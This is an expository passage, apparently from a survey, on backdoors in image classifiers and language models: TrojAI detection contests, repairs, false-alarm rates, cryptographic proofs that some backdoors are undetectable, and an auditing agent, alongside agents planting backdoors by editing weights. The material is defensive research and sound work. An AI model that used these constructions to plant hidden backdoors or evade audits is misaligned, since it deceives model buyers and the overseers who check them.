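The labels for the test networks were not public, so the researchers repeatedly held out a tenth of the labelled networks and tested the method on those. These scores are therefore not official contest scores. The method generally needed about 50 labelled networks to work well.

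### Winning without locating a trigger

A high score in these contests shows that a detector can separate two groups of networks. The linear classifier did this with a single number per network, which a buyer cannot check. Trigger inversion at least returns a pattern that a buyer can test by pasting it onto other images. In the final report, one team suggests screening networks quickly by their weights, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

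Some methods that analyze weights can also suggest which class a trigger targets. A team from the University of California, San Diego examined the last layer, which has one row of weights per class. If a trigger works on every image, the network has to assign a much wider range of activations to the target class than to the other classes. The inputs to this layer are usually zero or positive, so the easiest way to do this is for the target class's row to have more positive weights. If the rows of a five-class network add up to 10.2, 9.8, 10.5, 10.1 and 17.0, the last class is the suspected target. The test may fail for a trigger that works on only one class, and it doesn't show what the trigger looks like.

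SRI's researchers looked instead at which neurons tend to be active together. In a backdoored ResNet18, they found strong loops that linked early layers directly to late ones, and statistical tests confirmed a difference between backdoored and clean networks. Karayalçin and colleagues' weight score for transformers relies on a similar idea, that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. SRI's evidence is only correlational, since the researchers don't report breaking a loop to see whether the backdoor stops working.

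The labelled training networks are the least realistic part of the contests. An attacker who sells one backdoored network does not also supply 50 or 500 others, made in the same way and labelled as backdoored or clean. A defender could make their own, but would have to guess the attacker's data, network design, trigger and training settings. Round 13 shows how bad the results can be when the guess is wrong. Labelled networks can also help trigger inversion. One SRI detector reconstructs several possible triggers and passes them to a trained classifier, whose accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of labelled networks.

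The organisers recognised the problem and gradually released fewer training networks. Competitors had about 1,000 in each of the first four classification rounds in the table and 121 in round 13. In some later rounds they had only one clean and one backdoored network.

The programme also ran a contest on repairing image classifiers, in which SRI did very well by intervening on internal activations. SRI trained a network to correct the suspect classifier's activations on each new image, using the classifier's activations on 300 clean images for comparison. The organisers' score, called fidelity, multiplies the proportion of the attack's success that the repair removes by the proportion of accuracy it keeps. For clean networks, only the accuracy counts.

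| Repair | Attack success after repair | Clean accuracy, backdoored networks | Clean accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

SRI had trained the correcting network on 288 labelled classifiers, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 triggered images for each, so the network could learn what this family of triggers does to activations. A buyer would have much less data, and the result doesn't show that the method would work on an unfamiliar attack. The method also worked less well when the clean comparison images came from a different kind of picture, with the attack success rate rising from 18% to 29% in a separate test.

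### Natural triggers in clean networks

A detector that finds a working trigger may still be wrong to call the network trojaned, because clean networks can have natural triggers. To look for such networks, the TrojAI analysts took the best detector from each team and picked out the clean networks that at least half of these detectors got wrong. They picked out 7 of the 50 clean test networks in round 1; 2 of 72 in round 2; 11 of 144 in round 3; 6 of 144 in round 4; 8 of 72 in round 10; and 1 of 108 in round 11.

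These counts probably reflect how the detectors behave more than how common natural triggers are. The Purdue team reports that natural triggers were common in round 2, whose networks had no adversarial training, yet that round had only two candidates. By then, the best detectors may have been filtering out natural triggers, as Ex-Ray does. The round 4 candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean networks, which should make natural triggers rarer. The analysts say further work is needed to establish whether the candidates have natural triggers at all.

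A more direct experiment searched for patches that worked like triggers in the round 11 networks. The researchers optimised patches of three sizes, placed on the traffic sign or in the background, and tried five random starting points per network. Large background patches, 48 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image, almost always worked, apparently because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches usually worked less than 20% of the time. The most relevant patches covered 5 to 15% of the sign, as the planted polygons did.

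Some of these searches found the planted backdoor by accident. The researchers examined the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time in backdoored networks. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches produced that trigger's target label, and most looked similar to it. When the class had no planted trigger, 18% still produced the target label of some planted trigger.

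The researchers then excluded every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. Clean and backdoored networks were about equally vulnerable to these patches. The content of a patch also mattered, since almost all small patches of random noise or an unfamiliar sign worked less than 10% of the time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers did not distort the scores in this round.

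That is reassuring about round 11, but its networks had been trained to resist adversarial examples. Ordinary networks may have much stronger natural triggers, like those that caused many of ABS's false alarms in round 2. A threshold of 80% patch success might separate planted from natural triggers in one group of networks and fail in another.

Natural weaknesses can take forms other than patches. A network might learn that soccer fields indicate schools and then misclassify a military base with a soccer field as a school. The owner of the base could build a field to cause this error. To look for such weaknesses, the analysts trained a vision transformer to recognise about 60 kinds of facility in satellite images. They then compared its error rates by cloud cover, time of day, month and location.

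For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. The analysts had tried many time windows and chosen the one with the largest difference, but a gap this big is very unlikely to be chance. The time of day still may not be the cause, because the calculation assumes that time and location are independent, and satellites may photograph certain bases at certain hours. To show that the hour itself causes the errors, the analysts would have to change the lighting in an image and keep everything else the same.

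### False alarms when backdoors are rare

About half of the networks in a TrojAI round were backdoored. Suppose a detector flags 95% of backdoored networks and 5% of clean ones. In a round with 100 networks of each kind, it flags 95 backdoored networks and 5 clean ones, so 95% of the networks it flags are backdoored.

Now suppose a model repository scans 100,000 networks, and 1 in 1,000 is backdoored. The same detector catches 95 of the 100 backdoored networks and raises a false alarm on 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 98% of its 5,090 alarms are false. The detector's AUC is the same in both cases, because AUC doesn't depend on how common backdoors are.

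A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would confirm about 90 of the correct alarms and 250 of the false ones, so an alarm from both would be right about 27% of the time. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because 14% of the clean test networks in round 1 were each misclassified by at least half of the teams, and adding another detector wouldn't help much with networks like those.

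For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about 1 clean network in 1,050. The contests were too small to measure such a low rate. Round 11 had 108 clean test networks, and a detector with no false alarms on them could still plausibly have a false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 97% of the repository's alarms would be false. Showing that the rate is low enough would require testing the detector on more than 3,000 clean networks without a false alarm, and the seven image rounds in the table had roughly 700 in their test sets altogether.

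## What a clean scan can and cannot prove

Suppose again that a repository of 100,000 networks contains 100 backdoored ones, and that a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the clean ones. The detector clears 5 backdoored networks and 94,905 clean ones, so a cleared network has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000 before the scan. But this assumes that attackers use backdoors like those the detector was tested on. If attackers could make backdoored networks that looked just like clean ones to the detector, it would flag 5% of both, and the chance would stay at 1 in 1,000.

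Cryptographers have proved that attackers can make such networks for some kinds of model, if certain computational problems are as hard as most experts believe.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a client who pays a provider to train a classifier, such as a bank that wants to screen loan applications. A dishonest provider departs from the agreed training procedure, returns a backdoored classifier and keeps a secret key for finding a slight change to any input that flips the classifier's answer. The provider could then sell applicants a small change to their forms that guarantees approval.

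The auditor can be any program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Its advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[\text{flags a backdoored model}] - \Pr[\text{flags a clean model}]\big|$$

The detector in the repository example has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, compared with 0 for guessing. A backdoor is undetectable if every polynomial-time auditor's advantage is very close to zero and shrinks rapidly as the attacker uses larger keys and models. A black-box auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs, while a white-box auditor also sees the weights and training data.

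| Construction | Auditor | Models covered | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | White-box | One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | White-box | One hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights | Sparse PCA is hard |

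A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. One-way functions make it possible to build digital signatures that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the signature construction, the backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature.

No efficient search can find a trigger for this backdoor, even if the auditor has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. But they didn't try to hide the part of the network that checks signatures. An auditor who studied the network's internals might recognise that part and so discover the backdoor, and could then use it to test incoming images for valid signatures.

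The white-box constructions remove that opportunity, but only for much simpler models. The provider uses the agreed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the hidden layer's weights. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving the hard problem in the table's last column. Spectral tests on the weights fail for the same reason. A client could ask for cryptographic proof that the provider trained the model correctly, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers too.

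### A modified image classifier and the sparse PCA problem

No practical image classifier has a single hidden layer of random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the white-box approach to already trained convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker modifies only the final fully connected layers.

Their proof relies on sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noise. Suppose an auditor has many lists of 400 random numbers. Either the numbers are pure noise, or the noise varies slightly more along one hidden direction *v* that involves only 20 of the 400 positions:

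$$\mathcal{N}(0, I) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{N}(0,\ I + \theta\, v v^\top)$$

A spectral test would find *v* if the extra variance θ is large, because *v* is then the direction of greatest variance. If θ is small, chance variation in other directions hides *v*. The auditor could try every set of 20 positions, but there are about 3 × 10³³ of them. The assumption is that no efficient method does much better than guessing when θ is small enough. This assumption is supported by another problem that researchers believe is hard, finding a planted group of mutually connected points in a random network.

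A proof of undetectability also needs a description of clean weights, but nobody has a formula for the weights that ordinary training produces. Choudhary and colleagues therefore define their own reference distribution by adding random noise to some of a clean classifier's weights. The backdoored classifier has the same noise plus a component along a hidden direction. Telling the two apart is then a sparse PCA problem. Assuming that problem is computationally hard, any efficient auditor's advantage over random guessing approaches zero as the layers get wider.

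This matters only if the noisy reference counts as clean. The researchers assume that the clean classifier's top class leads by a margin on nearly all images, and that the noise changes each score by less than half that margin. If "stop" leads "speed limit" by 4 points and the noise moves each score by less than 2, the label stays the same. In their tests, the noisy and original classifiers agreed on 97.2 to 99.97% of images. The margin assumption covers ordinary images but may not hold for triggered ones. For those, the researchers rely on tests, in which the trigger's success rate on the noisy reference was within 1 percentage point of its rate on the original classifier.

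The theorem leaves open the possibility that a backdoored classifier looks different from one produced by ordinary training. An auditor might notice the noise, or compare the weights with those of the original public model and see that somebody had changed them. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector has to accept the noisy reference, since it behaves like the clean classifier. That is fair for detectors that must never reject a harmless model, but a cautious buyer can refuse any model with unexplained changes and would lose little by doing so.

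The bound is also weaker than the ones usual in cryptography. The advantage goes to zero as layers widen, but the theorem doesn't give its size for a layer of any particular width. The researchers tested three scanners on ten backdoored classifiers and ten noisy references for each of nine combinations of network and dataset. The totals are:

| Scanner | Backdoored classifiers flagged, of 90 | Noisy clean classifiers flagged, of 90 |
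|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

FeatureRE flagged nearly all the small convolutional networks, backdoored or not, and none of the others. The difference between UNICORN's results for backdoored and clean models may be more than chance but is too small to be useful. Some of the backdoored classifiers would have failed a simpler check of their accuracy. Backdooring ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 78.3%, which a buyer who knew the usual figure would notice. The vision transformers lost less than 1.5 points.

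### Whether internal interventions escape the theorems

The white-box theorems still apply when an auditor changes a network's activations. Anyone with the weights can run the network with any activations they choose, and each run takes about as long as an ordinary forward pass. Activation patching, neuron stimulation and searches like FeatureRE's are therefore among the efficient programs that the theorems cover. The theorems also cover the weight-only score for transformers and the linear classifier from the TrojAI rounds.

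An auditor can do better with information that the theorems leave out, such as a triggered image. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone who has seen a triggered input can easily copy their random-feature backdoors, because the trigger is the same for every input. Attribution maps and activation patching on a suspect image use this kind of evidence, so the theorems don't rule them out.

The theorems also apply only to backdoors made in particular ways. They don't imply that a BadNets sticker or a WaNet warp is undetectable, and scanners catch many of those. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker who can only poison labelled data can't plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender with as many labelled examples to learn. If training on the attacker's examples produces a model that recognises the trigger, the defender can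 run the same training and get a recogniser too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret. With the learnable rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. With the rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, attacker and defender both did no better than chance. The proof is only about reconstructing a trigger rule, so a defender might still be able to detect or remove the backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples with and without the trigger. A buyer scanning a new model doesn't have these, and can find even an ordinary poisoned network hard to recognise.

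### Checking each input as it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input activates one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a function, receives a random input as the trigger, and changes the function's output on that input and on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender then gets either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to say which.

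One defence is to train a new predictor on the suspect model's outputs for random inputs, since these outputs rarely include any that the attacker changed. The defender rejects an incoming input if the predictor and the suspect model disagree on it. Repeating the procedure with fresh samples and taking a vote makes the test more reliable.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of failing is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one changed answer per million inputs, the defender fails roughly once in 1,000 games. A large neural network has a far higher VC dimension, so the guarantee covers only much rarer triggers.

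Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn, but that none exists for general polynomial-size circuits if attackers can use a strong form of program obfuscation, which hides how a program works. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence could then protect every possible network. Whether an efficient defence could protect the networks that ordinary training produces remains open. Both proofs also assume that the attacker can't choose the trigger, although a real attacker can.

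### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares cleaning a model, whether or not it has a backdoor, to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The defender avoids running the model on the suspect input and works out the answer from the model's outputs on other inputs.

Suppose the correct output is always 2*x* + 1, but an attacker has made the model return 40 for *x* = 5. The defender queries the model at 1 and 2 instead, gets 3 and 5, and extends the line to *x* = 5, which gives 11. In higher dimensions, the defender estimates the output from two random points on a line through the suspect input, repeats this several times and takes the median. Most of the estimates are sound however well the backdoor is hidden, because the attacker can't corrupt many inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate.

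The proofs cover cases in which the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a type of function on yes-or-no inputs that includes shallow decision trees. Nothing suggests that the label "stop sign" is close to a linear function of the pixels. Extending the line also magnifies errors. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the basic linear method needs the model's ordinary answers to be 61,440 times as precise as the answer it guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no such method that only queries the model can beat training a new one from scratch for every kind of data, so some knowledge of the task is necessary.

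Randomised smoothing is easier to apply to images. It averages the model's answers over several copies of an image, each with different random noise added. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this stops any trigger much smaller than the noise from changing the answer, and that it preserves accuracy if the true labels change smoothly. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a bigger trigger. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can also corrupt the answers for a chosen image and everything close to it, so averaging returns the wrong answer.

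Fine-tuning also needs no detection, but its results are unpredictable. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the modified layers for 20 passes over a clean sample about 1% the size of the training set. The attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but stayed above 99% for the small convolutional network and the vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy often recovered after one pass, so a defender who checked only accuracy could wrongly think the repair had worked. After years of contests on removal as well as detection, Reese and colleagues concluded that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is completely clean.

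### An AI agent that reads the weights

Many real backdoors may be much easier to find than the ones in the theorems. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed that AI agents can plant backdoors in vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by editing their weights directly. They then gave an auditing agent read-only access to the weights of edited and unedited models. The agent couldn't run the models and had no sample images or clean copy for comparison, but it flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones.

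The agent's notes describe three patterns in the edited models:

- A few layers had unusually large weights or simple, low-rank changes, while neighbouring layers looked smooth.
- Changed weights in the image-processing part carried a signal through channels that were otherwise almost inactive.
- Weights near the output favoured particular words, such as "Safe", and suppressed competing ones, such as "Unsafe".

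When the agent found large weights in a clean model, it checked whether they were a normal feature of the architecture or a path dedicated to one output word. This check gives more specific evidence than a single anomaly score, and another person can verify it.

Dabholkar and colleagues describe only seven edited models, made from five originals, and don't state how many audits they ran. If the clean set was just the five originals, seeing no false alarms would still be consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The agent also had to decide whether a model had been edited, not whether it had a backdoor. Other researchers edit weights directly to improve models, and an audit of this kind might flag harmless edits too, but Dabholkar and colleagues report no test on models with such edits.

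The edits changed less than 0.03% of each model's weights, which probably made them easier to see. A backdoor made by editing a few weights by hand needs a complete path from the trigger to the output in a small part of the network, and that path stands out from its surroundings. Ordinary training can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, which is why weight analysis did worse on the large networks in TrojAI. In the sparse PCA construction, added noise hides the change. The agent's success therefore doesn't conflict with the theorems or show that the agent would find a backdoor that came from poisoned data. A weight audit could also miss an architecture backdoor, which hides the behaviour in the network's structure and which Reese and colleagues list as a separate category.

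### The same backdoor in different uses

A test-based audit covers only the uses of a model that the auditor tried. This matters for CLIP, whose image and text networks can be used together or separately. One company may train a classifier on the image features, while another uses the full model to search for pictures that match a phrase. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) varied how CLIP models with known backdoors were used, without changing their weights.

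In four of the five backdoored models, the backdoor worked almost every time when a classifier used the image features. In searches that matched images with text, three of those four models scored 0.0001 and the other scored 0.001. These results are not directly comparable with the classifier results, because choosing one of ten classes is easier than retrieving a particular target from a large collection. But an auditor who tested only the search function would have seen almost no sign of the backdoors.

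To find out where each backdoor acted, Xiang and colleagues combined the image network from one model with the text network from another. In BadEncoder, one of the four attacks that worked through the image features, the backdoored image network produced the target class 99.98% of the time even when paired with a clean text network. When a clean image network was paired with the backdoored text network, the rate fell to 9.9%, about chance for ten classes. This causal test, which is like activation patching on a much larger scale, located the backdoor in the image network.

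When the model classified images with text prompts, another of the four backdoors needed both a trigger in the image and a specially trained prompt. With both, it always worked, but when the researchers replaced either one with a clean version, its success rate fell to about 10%. An auditor who had the trigger but tested it only with an ordinary prompt would have missed this backdoor, although a classifier built on the image features would have exposed it.

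The researchers also made a model with a backdoor in the text network. A triggered phrase behaved like the attacker's target phrase 99.1% of the time, while the rate was 0.17% in tests that used only the image network. Most of these experiments used one size of CLIP and the small CIFAR-10 images, so the numbers may differ for other models and datasets. People who publish a CLIP model in a repository can't know how every user will combine its parts, and a test of its image features alone would have missed the text backdoor.
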